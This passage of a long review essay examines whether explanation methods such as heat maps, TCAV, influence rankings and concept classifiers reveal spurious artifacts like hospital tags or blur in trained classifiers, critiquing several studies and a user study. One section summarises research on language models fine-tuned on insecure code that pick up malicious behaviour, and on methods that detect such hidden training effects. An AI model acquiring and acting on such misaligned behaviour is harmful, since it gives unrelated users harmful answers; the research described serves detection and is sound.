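By the paper's own guide, these similarities are weak at best. Part of the drop may come from the measure, though. By the SSIM formula, a black map scores 1 in every window where the ideal map is also black, and almost 0 where the ideal map is fully bright. If a tag fills 5% of the picture, a black map scores about 0.95. If a blurred background fills 60%, it scores about 0.4. K-SSD is thus higher for small artifacts than for large ones even when the explanation is blank. The low scores still count against the maps, because they show that little in them resembles the blurred area, but the gap between the tag and blur scores is not a reliable measure of how much harder blur is to detect.

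A table in the same paper's appendix does not fit these results. For models that rely on the blur in hand radiographs, it reports scores of 0.70 for the input gradient, 0.84 for SmoothGrad, 0.49 for Integrated Gradients and 0.92 for Guided Backpropagation. The scores are labeled "SISM-GT", which the paper does not define. Matching tables give SISM-GT scores for the tag and the stripes. The stripe scores of 0.59 to 0.89 reported earlier come from these tables, so they are not comparable with the K-SSD figures for blur. On SISM-GT, the blur looks about as easy to detect as the tag. The paper does not reconcile the two sets of numbers, and its conclusion that all four methods struggle with blur follows the K-SSD figures.

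TCAV missed the blur even though Adebayo and colleagues specified blur as the concept to test and supplied examples. It should detect blur better than a heat map does, because it tests for a property regardless of position. The difficulty with blur is therefore not just that heat maps show where a feature is rather than what it is. The concept vector may have been a poor match for whatever the network computes from a blurred background, but the experiment does not settle this.

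### Networks that have to use the artifact

Zhou and colleagues avoided the ideal map. They collected 1,200 Flickr photographs for each of several bird species and trained a ResNet-34, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, to distinguish two easily confused species at a time. With their label reassignment at $r = 0.5$, each photograph has a 50% chance of keeping its label, so the bird gives no information about the new label. They then manipulated only the photographs with a positive new label. On a test set of 200 photographs, a network that ignored the manipulation would have less than one chance in $10^{40}$ of reaching 95% accuracy.

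They used five manipulations:

- a blur outside a central circle
- a dimming of the centre
- a wave of hue shifts inside a vertical stripe
- random pixel noise inside a vertical stripe
- a watermark, made up of "IMG" and four random digits, at a random position within a fixed rectangle

They trained 100 networks, each with a random species pair and a random manipulation, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. They tested the input gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP on these networks.

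Their measure is the share of a map's total attribution that falls on the pixels that matter. If $s_i$ is the score of feature $i$, $D$ is the number of features, and $F$ is the set of pixels in question, then:

$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D} |s_i|}$$

$F$ consists of every pixel that the manipulation could have changed, even in photographs that were left alone, because a network can legitimately use the absence of an artifact. Suppose every photograph has a watermark at either the top or the bottom, depending on its class. A network could recognize the class with the bottom watermark by checking that the top edge is empty. A test that accepted only the bottom edge would then penalize a map that faithfully highlighted the top edge.

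Since nothing outside $F$ could have helped these networks, Attr% should be close to 100%. No method reached this consistently. SHAP did best, with 69% of its attribution on regions that averaged 40% of the image, where a random map would put about 40%. A pixel inside the region thus received a little over three times as much attribution as one outside, but almost a third of the attribution went to pixels that could not have contributed to the accuracy.

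Attr% is a strict measure because it adds up absolute values, so faint noise over a large area lowers the score considerably. A map could look right to a viewer and still score well below 100%. The scores also depended strongly on the type of manipulation, which is harder to excuse because an engineer who doesn't know which artifact she is facing cannot tell whether her method suits it.

The researchers also tracked attribution to the artifact during training. As accuracy rises on these data, the networks must be relying more on the artifact, so attribution to it should rise too. SHAP showed this trend most consistently, but only for the watermark. The trend was slight or noisy for other methods and artifacts.

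### Does visibility matter?

The tag and the blur in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment differ in size, shape and kind as well as visibility. Zhou and colleagues varied only visibility. They kept the manipulated region fixed and trained networks at five levels of visibility. For example, the blur's standard deviation ranged from 2 to 10 pixels, the noise replaced 2% to 10% of the pixels in the stripe, and the watermark's type was 7 to 15 pixels high. SHAP's attribution to watermarks was the only one that rose consistently with visibility.

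This result weakens "non-visible" as an explanation for the blur scores, because a stronger blur should have been easier to detect if visibility were the obstacle. The kind of artifact probably matters more than how conspicuous it is, but with only 20 networks for each manipulation, in four groups of five, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The exception isn't very reassuring, because SHAP improves on the large watermarks that a person would be most likely to notice without help.

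Zhou and colleagues also raised $r$ from 0.5 towards 1, which made the birds informative again. The network may then use both the bird and the artifact, and no single split of the credit is correct. They used the Shapley value, the rule from game theory behind SHAP, as a reasonable standard. It averages how much a group of features adds to accuracy when it is added first and when it is added last. For a classifier with accuracy near 100%, the artifact's share of the credit must then be at least $1.5 - r$, which is all of the credit at $r = 0.5$ and 70% at $r = 0.8$.

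SHAP's attribution to watermarks fell as $r$ rose, as this standard predicts. The input gradient also followed the predicted range for watermarks, but only on photographs that had a watermark. The pattern did not appear for the other artifacts, even with SHAP, which is supposed to approximate Shapley values.

### When the evidence is a missing object

The maps often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects the watermark when it is present and otherwise predicts the negative class. They add that perturbation methods such as LIME can easily hide an existing watermark but can hardly construct a missing one. A map of a photograph without a watermark may therefore mislead people about the real reason for the prediction.

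*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) isolated the problem with a small network trained to detect whether an image contained a green pixel. Images in both classes also had 8 to 12 pixels of other colours. After training, the network's output for "no green pixel" rose with the other colours and fell with green. For an image without green, the Integrated Gradients map highlighted only the pixels of other colours. Those pixels raised the score but could not separate the classes.

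When a model relies on the absence of an object, the proposed remedy is to explain the same output on images from the other class. On an image with a green pixel, the map for "no green pixel" gives that pixel a negative value, showing that its presence counts against the class. The method must keep the sign. A map of absolute values, like the basic input gradient, would not show the direction of the effect. The engineer also needs an image that contains the object. If a model predicts severe arthritis whenever a tag is missing, she has to explain the score for severe arthritis on a tagged radiograph, which she has little reason to do unless she already suspects the tag.

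Networks trained on ordinary photographs also use the absence of features. Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most strongly activated each unit in the last layer before the output and inserted into each image a patch of the kind that most suppresses that unit. In a ResNet-50, these patches lowered the average activation from 0.18 to 0.03, while random patches lowered it only to 0.16.

The same group also experimented with photographs of skin lesions. In the training data, every benign lesion had a colourful patch beside it and no malignant lesion did. Engineers sometimes correct such a model by penalizing attribution to the patch during training. When the penalty applied only to the map for "benign", the model correctly classified 88% of malignant lesions without a patch, but only 17% of those with one. It had apparently kept using the absence of a patch as a sign of malignancy.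 When the researchers extended the penalty to the map for "malignant", accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch rose to 43%.

On test images with the same bias as the training data, the patch received 8% of the attribution under the ordinary penalty and 7% under the extended one. The two models therefore look almost the same on the usual heat map, although one classifies malignant lesions with patches much more accurately. Hesse and colleagues consider the extended model largely free of the bias because it matches a model trained without the bias on images that have no patches. But adding a patch cuts the extended model's accuracy on malignant lesions from 88% to 43%.

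### Articles in beer reviews

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on text. They assigned random labels to beer reviews, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The articles made up 7.9% of the words, and only they carried information about the label. The network reached over 97% accuracy, so it must have used them.

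This network had an attention mechanism, which weights each word position when combining them into one summary of the review. People often treat these weights as a measure of importance. In the first network, the articles received 8.6% of the total weight, barely more than their share of the words. Over 11 training runs, the average was 10.3%.

One plausible reason is that attention acts on vectors rather than on the words themselves. An earlier part of the network turns each word into a vector that also reflects the words around it. The vector for "beer" can already contain the information that "the" came before it, so the network can put its attention weight on "beer".

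In image models, a newer concept method, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), can also direct attention to the wrong part of the image. An SAE is a network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a few active features out of many, without using labels. People often interpret a feature by looking at the image patches where it is most active. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) compared those patches with the regions that cause the activation. Of the first 100 features in each layer, the patches and regions were inconsistent for about 14% at layer 22, the worst layer, and for very few in the early layers.

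Rationale models seem to avoid the problem by design, because they first select some words and then classify the review from those words alone. When all the articles were informative, all but one of these models selected them almost perfectly. The exception tended to pick the first few words of each review.

In a harder version of the task, the researchers split each review in half and let the articles depend on the label in only one half. In the other half, all the articles were set to "a" or all to "the", at random. The rationale models still selected almost only articles, but they included some from the uninformative half and missed some that carried the label. These errors were most pronounced in models trained by reinforcement learning, in which the selector learns by trial and error. A reader of those rationales would correctly suspect the articles but would be wrong about which ones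 mattered. On the same data, attention weights varied widely between runs. In one version, the informative articles received 15.9% of the weight on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points.

### Spread-out signals and relations between parts

"Non-visible" only means that a person does not see a distinct object or pattern, but it is easily confused with two other properties. A signal is distributed if it covers the whole input, so no single region is the correct one to highlight. It is relational if it depends on how parts of the input fit together rather than on any part alone. These properties can occur separately. For example, a strong colour cast is distributed but easy to see, and a slight texture change in one corner may be non-visible but local.

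Adebayo and colleagues' blur is non-visible and confined to the background. Zhou and colleagues also required local manipulations, and their hue shift affected only a stripe. Attr% could not have been used to test a shift over the whole image, because every map, including a random one, would score 100%. Neither image experiment tested a relational signal. The split beer reviews come closest, because an article matters only in one half of the text.

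More recent work has begun to test heat maps on distributed signals, where the evidence is a statistic spread over the whole image. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built a detector for AI-generated photographs in marketplace reviews. They deleted the regions that a map highlighted and checked whether the detector's score fell more than when they deleted regions chosen by a random map. Of 17 maps, 12 beat the random map on photographs with a local edit, but only 8 did on fully generated ones. No variant of Grad-CAM beat it on either type. On an earlier detector that classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, no map beat the random one.

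Some maps can therefore highlight the regions that matter more than others even when the signal covers the whole image. Kuturin and colleagues caution that passing this test does not make a map a faithful explanation. The test also checks only where the important regions are. A moderator who sees one object highlighted in a fully generated photograph could easily infer that someone had edited that object, and deleting the object would not reveal her mistake.

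Another approach compares heat maps from several models. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, study classifiers that may use a person's sex as a shortcut. They divide each heat map into blocks, rank the blocks by attribution, and take each block's median rank over the test set. They do this for the model under test, a model trained to predict sex, and a reference model trained on balanced data. If the rankings for the tested model and the sex model are similar, beyond what the reference model's ranking accounts for, the tested model probably relies on cues to sex.

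This correlation was 0.96 for hair colour in photographs of faces and 0.91 for fluid around the lungs in chest radiographs, using ResNet-50 models trained on strongly biased data and a 16-by-16 grid. The blocks that contributed most were around the lower part of the face in the photographs. They were scattered in the radiographs, which fits a diffuse signal, though Achara and colleagues say they cannot be certain of this.

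The researchers used the blocks to weaken the shortcut regions inside the model and strengthen the others, but this helped much less when the blocks were scattered. For the faces, accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 21% to 75% with a ResNet-50. For the radiographs, it rose from 26% to 30% with the same architecture and fell slightly with another. The diffuse signal may not be the only reason for the smaller gain, since fluid around the lungs also has no fixed place in the image.

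Their method also requires the user to name the attribute and supply labels for it. A follow-up, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026), sorts the maps of individual images into recurring patterns, so that a shortcut in a few images does not disappear in the average. It still starts from a known attribute. Both methods can therefore confirm suspected signals that nobody can see, but they do not help an engineer who has no suspicion to test.

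Distributed signals can also overlap. If a model uses both the texture and the colour of a background, a heat map over the pixels cannot separate the two. Delzer and Bender note that attributions from deeper layers sometimes can, because those layers tend to represent such concepts in different channels. But a person cannot interpret these attributions as a picture, so software has to sort them into groups first.

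Relational signals have received the least testing. Hesse and colleagues hand-built a small network that detects motion from two consecutive frames, so its evidence lies in the relation between the frames. Integrated Gradients faithfully explained an output that combined both directions of motion. For an output that required rightward motion and no leftward motion, it showed only the rightward motion.

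A simpler case shows why the right location may not be enough. Suppose each radiograph has a mark in two corners, with values $a$ and $b$ that are either $1$ or $-1$, and the model's score is their product:

$$S(a,b) = ab, \qquad \left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial a}\right| = |b| = 1, \qquad \left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial b}\right| = |a| = 1$$

The score is high when the marks match and low when they differ, but the input-gradient map is equally bright on both marks in every case. The engineer would learn from the map that both corners matter. To learn that the model compares the marks, she would have to change one at a time and see how the effect depends on the other mark.

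## What explanations contain when nobody knows what to look for

An engineer who doesn't suspect the hospital tag may well look only at radiographs without one. The heat maps for these images can't highlight the tag, but they might still differ from a sound model's maps, because training with the tag may have changed how the network uses the joint. If the maps do differ, she could in principle notice a problem before she ever saw a tag.

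Adebayo and colleagues tested this with their cause-for-concern measure (CCM). They took an ordinary image $x$ without the artifact, explained it with a faulty model and with a clean one, and computed the similarity $S$ of the two explanations:

$$\mathrm{CCM} = S\big(E_{\text{faulty}}(x),\; E_{\text{clean}}(x)\big)$$

For heat maps, $S$ is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which they also used for K-SSD. A high CCM means that the two models' maps look alike on ordinary images, so someone who sees only such images has no cause for concern. These are the values for models that rely on the tag or the blur:

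| Artifact and task | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, hand radiographs | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, knee radiographs | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Tag, dog breeds | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Blur, hand radiographs | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, knee radiographs | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Blur, dog breeds | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.71 |

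The paper concludes that heat maps do not reveal the tag when the user doesn't know about it. That may well be right, but the similarity scores don't establish it. Guided Backpropagation fits the conclusion, scoring 0.64 to 0.75 for the tag. The other three methods score 0.32 to 0.42, and the paper's guide calls 0.2 to 0.4 weak similarity. By that guide, the faulty model's maps look quite unlike the clean model's, which ought to be a cause for concern. These three methods score even lower for the blur on every task, so an unsuspected blur should be easier to detect than an unsuspected tag.

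### Two sound models also disagree

The table does not include the similarity between two clean models. Networks that start from different random weights can reach similar accuracy in different ways, and their heat maps may differ for that reason alone.

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) trained the same network design twice on chest radiographs, without planting a fault in either network, and compared the saliency maps using SSIM. SmoothGrad's maps had an SSIM of only 0.176 for detecting a collapsed lung and 0.270 for pneumonia. Six of the eight methods tested scored below 0.5 for collapsed lung. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, a study of glaucoma diagnosis, found similarly weak agreement for two of its four network designs.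 The median correlation between maps from models trained on different parts of the data was generally between 0 and 0.25 for those two designs and higher for the others.

A SmoothGrad similarity of 0.39 between a faulty and a clean hand model is therefore no lower than one might get from two sound models. The chest and hand figures come from different images and networks, so we can't subtract one from the other. A fair test would use the same hand radiographs to check whether a faulty model differs from clean models more than the clean models differ from each other. Adebayo and colleagues had trained five models of each kind, so they could have made this comparison.

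Even a reliable difference would be of little use to the engineer, because she has only one model. To compute a CCM, she needs a second model for the same task that she knows is clean, and if she had one, she could give it to the hospital instead. The measure is also symmetric, so if she compared her model with one of unknown quality and the maps differed, she would not know which model to distrust.

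### Clinical concepts and similar-looking neighbours

With TCAV, the engineer can test every clinical concept on her list and still have no sign of the tag. A simplified calculation shows why. Let $g$ be the gradient of the pre-puberty score at some layer of a clean model, and suppose that learning the tag only adds a direction $u$ to it with weight $\beta$. The sensitivity to a clinical concept with vector $v_C$ becomes:

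$$(g + \beta u)\cdot v_C = g\cdot v_C + \beta\,(u\cdot v_C)$$

If the tag direction is perpendicular to the "wrist" vector, the last term is zero and the sensitivity to "wrist" does not change, however large $\beta$ is. If the two directions are not quite perpendicular, the sensitivity shifts. But a TCAV score is the share of images with a positive sensitivity, so the shift affects the score only if it changes the sensitivity's sign for some images.

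The experimental results were consistent with this. On hand radiographs, Adebayo and colleagues compared the scores of faulty and clean models for the clinical concepts alone, which were three sets of finger joints, the two forearm bones and the wrist. Using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, they found no significant difference for any of the three artifacts, though this doesn't prove the scores were identical. Even if they had found a difference, the engineer would have had only a somewhat unusual score for the wrist, and it is hard to see how she would have traced that to a hospital tag.

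Training point ranking did no better. On ordinary images, the share of top-ranked training images that came from the test image's own class did not distinguish faulty models from clean ones. On tagged images, the faulty models had a higher share, which Adebayo and colleagues warn can give "illusory confidence".

Suppose the engineer explains a prediction for a tagged hand image from the pre-puberty class. For a model that relies on the bones, the top ten images might include seven from that class and three of slightly older children with similar bones. For a model that relies on the tag, the top ten are all tagged images from the right class. If she chooses between the models by the share of top-ten images from the right class, she will choose the one that relies on the tag instead of the bones. The researchers also saw this share rise in their faulty knee models.

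Automatic concept-based explanation (ACE) avoids the need to list concepts by hand. It cuts images into segments, groups similar segments, and runs TCAV with each group as a concept. The tag could then become a candidate without anyone suggesting it, provided that the segmentation isolates it. When Adebayo and colleagues ran several segmentation algorithms on images with the artifacts, the algorithms isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and were ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

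This is close to decisive for the stripes and the blur, because a later stage can't group segments that don't exist. I am less sure that ACE would miss the tag. ACE pools segments from many images, so if it isolates the tag in a quarter of 40 tagged radiographs, it has about ten tag segments, which might still form a group. The experiment stopped at segmentation, so it did not test this. It also used images that contained the artifact, and an engineer who doesn't suspect the artifact would first have to come across such images.

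### How many images she would have to open

If an artifact occurs in a share $p$ of the images and she opens $n$ of them at random, the probability that at least one contains it is:

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If an artifact appears in 1% of images, the probability that a random sample of 50 contains at least one image with the artifact is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%. With 300 images, it is about 95%. In general, a 95% chance requires inspecting roughly $3/p$ images, where $p$ is the fraction of images with the artifact.

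She probably needs to see more than one tagged radiograph, though, to notice that the tag and the diagnosis go together. Her chance of seeing at least two among the 300 is about 80%, and of seeing at least three about 58%.

She also has to recognize the tag as a problem when it comes up. Suppose she does so one time in five, independently each time. Her chance of recognizing it in any one inspection is then 0.2% instead of 1%. After 300 inspections, her chance of having recognized it at least once is 45%, and she needs about 1,500 to reach 95%. The independence assumption is optimistic, because a person who has dismissed a bright corner once will probably dismiss it again.

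Choosing which class to explain is less of an obstacle. A model that relies almost completely on the tag will assign nearly every tagged knee to grade 2, the class the tag accompanies, so if she always explains the predicted class, she will usually explain the right one.

Each artifact that Adebayo and colleagues planted in their training data appeared in every image of one class. With five classes of equal size, ten random training images would include at least one with a given artifact 89% of the time. The CCM therefore describes a user whose images are particularly unhelpful, such as a set from another hospital that lacks the artifact. An engineer who can sample from the data that caused the fault will soon view an image with the artifact, and her main difficulty is then noticing it.

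Some artifacts are too rare to find by sampling. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a pattern to a handful of training images from one class. They then counted the test images on which adding the same pattern noticeably raised the predicted probability of that class. (The threshold for the rise was one divided by the number of classes, so the prediction itself did not have to change.) When the pattern was fixed, strong random noise, one to three altered images in a training set of 50,000 or 60,000 were enough for the networks to learn the connection. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed, staying between 87.6% and 89.3% across all their models for one collection of small photographs.

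The effect also occurred with natural features such as an autumn setting. In five of nine trials, ten training photographs that paired a setting with one kind of object significantly increased the number of other objects the network misclassified as that kind.

If three images in 60,000 have the artifact, an engineer who inspects 300 at random has about a 1.5% chance of seeing at least one of them. For a 95% chance, the engineer would have to inspect the heat maps of about 38,000 images, which nobody does.

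### A classifier that reads the heat maps

So far, explanations have been judged by a person or by a similarity formula used in place of one. Cardozo and colleagues objected that neither can measure how much information an explanation contains. Heat maps from faulty and clean models might differ in a way that SSIM doesn't capture and a person can't see.

Like K-SSD, the CCM hardly distinguishes an ideal heat map from pure noise. In the same toy task with a planted stripe, the faulty model's ideal maps highlight the place where the stripe would be, even for images of the stripe's class that have no stripe. The CCM should be low for these maps, because the ideal maps for the two kinds of model look so different. It was 0.991, compared with 0.996 for maps of pure noise, so a reader who saw either number alone would conclude that the method was useless.

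Their replacement, Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS), trains a classifier to look at an explanation and decide whether it came from a faulty or a clean model. The idea comes from information theory. Let $P_f$ be the distribution of explanations from faulty models and $P_c$ the distribution from clean ones. If the two kinds are equally common, the average loss $\ell$ of the best possible classifier, measured in bits, is:

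$$\ell = 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_f, P_c)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The classifier can only guess in the first case and can always be right in the second. Real classifiers fell too far short of the best possible one to give usable values of $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead, where 0.5 corresponds to guessing. Accuracy has an advantage over the earlier measures because it means the same thing for a heat map, a list of training images and a set of concepts.

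They used two collections of simple computer-drawn shapes, the flat dSprites and the three-dimensional 3dshapes, with a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe or noise over the whole image as the artifact. For each artifact they trained 100 faulty and 100 clean models. The classifier learned from explanations of 70 models of each kind, and they tested it on the remaining 30 of each, with images that neither the models nor the classifier had trained on. The explanations were Integrated Gradients heat maps, rankings of influential training examples, and the output of a method that predicts concepts from the network's activations:

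| Shapes and artifact | Heat maps | Influential examples | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.799 | 0.887 | 0.715 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.831 | 0.881 | 0.707 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.717 | 0.795 | 0.744 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 0.675 | 0.595 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 0.996 | 0.867 | 0.720 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.987 | 0.703 | 0.569 |

These accuracies combine images with and without the artifact. The most informative results are for images that had no artifact and were not from the class it accompanied, since nothing in such an image should reveal the fault. For these images, the heat-map accuracy was only 0.590 to 0.689 on dSprites, but 0.984 to 1.00 on 3dshapes. The CCM for the same 3dshapes models was between 0.81 and 0.85, which is high similarity under Adebayo and colleagues' guide. A classifier can therefore separate two sets of maps almost perfectly even when they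 are very similar by SSIM.

Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious signal in these maps that a person might use. They were also puzzled that predicted concepts scored slightly above 0.5 on images unrelated to the artifact. They suggest that learning an artifact for one class may change how a network extracts features for all the other classes.

### What the classifier had been told

The result contradicts the stronger reading of the 2022 paper, that heat maps of ordinary images contain no information about an unknown artifact. The 3dshapes heat maps clearly contained some. But the classifier was trained on 140 models labelled as faulty or clean, and every faulty one relied on the same artifact as the faulty models in the test. An engineer can't build that training set for an artifact she hasn't thought of. If she knew enough to train 70 models with a hospital tag, she could instead paste the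 tag onto some radiographs and count how many predictions changed.

Strictly speaking, then, the classifier confirms a known artifact. The person reading its verdict may not know about the artifact, but whoever prepared the training data had to supply it. The output is also only "faulty" or "clean", so even a correct "faulty" verdict would not tell the engineer what the fault is, though it would give her a reason to keep searching.

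A more demanding experiment would train the classifier on models with squares and stripes and test it on models with noise. If it still did well, faulty models would have something in common that a detector could learn in advance. The published scores use one artifact at a time, so they don't show whether this is true. The classifier may also be detecting something other than reliance on the artifact. The two groups of models learned from different data, and any lasting difference this left in the models would help the classifier tell them apart, even one unrelated to the artifact.

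Accuracy measured on equal numbers of faulty and clean models also overstates how reliable a detector's alarms are when faulty models are rare. Suppose one model in 20 is faulty and the detector misclassifies 20% of maps from both faulty and clean models, about the same error rate as on dSprites with the square. Of 1,000 maps, each from a different model, 50 come from faulty models, and the detector flags 40 of them. It also flags 190 of the 950 maps from clean models, so about one alarm in six is correct. Combining many maps from the same model would help, but less than if their errors were independent, since a model that looks odd in one map may look odd in all of them.

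To flag models with unusual maps without using faulty examples, the engineer would need a collection of models to define what is usual. If those models were all trained on the same hospital's radiographs, they may all rely on the tag, and a model that uses the bones would be the outlier.

### Searching without labelled faulty models

Later work has tried to get this kind of information without a set of models labelled as faulty, for example by using the model's mistakes. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) describes each test image by the influence that every training image has on it, compresses these influences into a short vector, and groups test images with similar vectors. Mistakes in the same group should have the same cause in the training data. For a group with low accuracy, the method lists the most harmful training images, which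 the paper calls opponents.

They planted a tag, stripes or a blur in all training radiographs of the mid-puberty class, left the test images unchanged, and searched for groups of at least 25 images on which the model's accuracy was 40% or less. For each artifact, the worst group consisted of mid-puberty hands, which the model apparently could not recognize without the artifact. About 80% of the opponents had the artifact. The method used no list of artifacts and no clean model, and it worked about as well for the blur as for the tag.

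Every mid-puberty training image had the artifact, so the 80% is also the share of opponents from the mid-puberty class, and it doesn't show that the method singled out the tag. The figure would still give the engineer a useful clue, because she would expect the most harmful images to come from a class that the model confuses with the right one. In the same paper's test on ordinary photographs, for example, the opponents for misclassified sidewinders, a kind of rattlesnake, were horned vipers. When the most harmful images have the correct label, something about them is odd. She could find a tag by looking at the images, but she might not see a blur.

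That test on photographs also produced a pattern nobody had planted. One group mixed vine snakes with analogue clocks, and the opponents shown all contained a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake.

Wang and colleagues state two limits. The validation data must contain the kind of mistake the user hopes to find, and the user must still work out which feature of the opponents caused it. The first limit is a serious problem for the knee model, because if the hospital's test images also have tags, there may be no group of mistakes to find. Influence on ordinary images can reveal an unsuspected artifact, but only once the artifact no longer correlates with the diagnosis.

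Other methods examine the model's weights. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) presents one that detects and names spurious correlations without counterexamples, which are images where the usual pairing of feature and label does not hold. Such a method would not need the model to make mistakes that reveal the correlation. The paper reports results in vision, language and medicine.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically when such a search should succeed. It studies language models fine-tuned on a specialised dataset, such as insecure computer code. Every example teaches the task but also seems to be written by someone malicious, and the model may pick up that malice and give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Fine-tuning adds a matrix $\Delta W$ to a layer's weights.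 Because the task varies between examples, it pushes the weights in many directions, while the apparent malice pushes them in the same direction every time and so should dominate $\Delta W$.

The strongest input and output directions of $\Delta W$ are its top singular vectors, $v_1$ and $u_1$. If $v_S$ and $u_S$ are the true directions of the spurious factor, then under the paper's assumptions:

$$|u_1^\top u_S|\cdot|v_1^\top v_S| \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{2\rho}{\sqrt{r}} - \varepsilon$$

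Here $\rho$ is the strength of the task's average push relative to the spurious push, $r$ is the number of directions over which the task spreads, and $\varepsilon$ is an error that shrinks as the dataset grows. A value of 1 on the left-hand side means perfect recovery. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, the guarantee is 0.9 if the task's push is a fifth as strong as the spurious one and spreads over 16 directions. It drops to zero if the two are equally strong and the task spreads over four directions.

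The experiments support the idea. When the researchers retrained a large coding model with the direction they had found blocked, it lost all of its measured misalignment and kept 98% of its performance on the task. But they knew beforehand which bad behaviour to measure. The procedure returns a pair of vectors, and someone who knows the field must inspect them and judge whether they represent something spurious. The theory also assumes that the factor is present in every training example, so it would not cover a tag that appears on one radiograph in a hundred.

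Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, obtained something closer to a description in words. They ran 10,000 unrelated texts through a language model before and after further training, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens (words or pieces of words). They translated these averages into related words, and also added them to the model's activations while it wrote, to see which topics dominated its text. They gave the results to a second language model and asked it to identify the subject of the further training, without any hints.

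With the activation differences, it identified the broad subject for 91% of 33 models, using at most five test prompts per model. The best version without them did so for 39%, using up to 50 prompts. Specific details were harder to identify. With the differences, the answers received one of the two highest grades on a five-point scale for only 30% of the models, compared with 1% without them.

Comparing a model with its own earlier version avoids part of the trouble with the CCM, because the two do not come from separate random initializations. The earlier version only has to predate the data that caused the fault, and it need not be good at the task. Many image networks start as public models trained on everyday photographs, so an engineer might have such a version even when she has no clean knee model.

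She would still need a strong trace, and the strong traces in these experiments came from training on little besides the special texts. Broad training, such as the kind that turns a language model into a chat assistant, left few or no readable traces. When Minder and colleagues mixed the special texts with an equal amount of unrelated text, the average grade no longer rose above 2, the grade for identifying only the broad subject. Training on a large, varied set of radiographs that contains a hospital tag is probably more like training on that mixture than like training only on documents about baking cakes.

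## Whether people reject faulty models and accept clean ones

Unlike the classifier in the experiments with simple shapes, the engineer cannot train on explanations from labelled models. She has to look at the explanations and decide whether to recommend the model. She can mistakenly recommend a model that relies on the hospital tag or hold back one that uses the joint. The second mistake matters because an explanation that makes people doubt every model will look very effective in a study that contains only faulty ones, as the wolf experiment did.

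### Ratings from 200 people

Adebayo and colleagues included both faulty and clean models in a user study with 200 participants, published in 2022 alongside the K-SSD and CCM measurements. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("Definitely Not") to 5 ("Definitely"), and gave a reason. The researchers randomly assigned them to an informed group, which was told about potential spurious signals, or a blinded group, which was not. The explanations were SmoothGrad heat maps, TCAV scores, and a ranking of training images by influence. Participants in a control condition saw only the model's predictions.

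Only 21 of these people described themselves as practitioners, though the paper sometimes uses that word for the whole group. Another 30 said they were machine learning researchers. Of the rest, 50 reported major familiarity with the field, 47 limited familiarity and 52 none. About half had trained a model before. The published ratings combine these groups, so they reflect the views of a mixed audience, not of engineers in particular.

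These are the median ratings, with a dagger for results that the paper marks as statistically significant:

| What participants saw | Clean model, blinded | Clean model, informed | Faulty model, blinded | Faulty model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4† | 4† | 3† | 3 |
| TCAV | 4† | 3 | 3† | 2† |
| Influence ranking | 3† | 3 | 3† | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method led blinded participants to reject faulty models conclusively. Among informed participants, only those shown TCAV scores did so, with a median of 2.

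Explanations lowered even blinded participants' ratings of the faulty model, though not enough for outright rejection. Its median rating was 4 among people who saw only predictions and 3 with each kind of explanation. The clean model kept its median of 4 with SmoothGrad and TCAV, so participants who saw those explanations slightly favored it over the faulty one. With the influence ranking, the clean model's median also fell to 3, which suggests that the ranking made people hesitant about both models.

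Very different ratings on a five-point scale can have the same median. If 13 of 25 people choose 4, the median is 4 whether the other 12 choose 1 or 5, but the mean is 2.56 in the first case and 4.48 in the second. The paper compares the mean rating under each explanation with the control mean, which is probably why SmoothGrad has a significant result for clean models even though its median equals the control's. The table also doesn't give separate ratings for different artifacts, although the heat maps had shown the tag much better than the blur.

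### More cautious, or better at telling models apart

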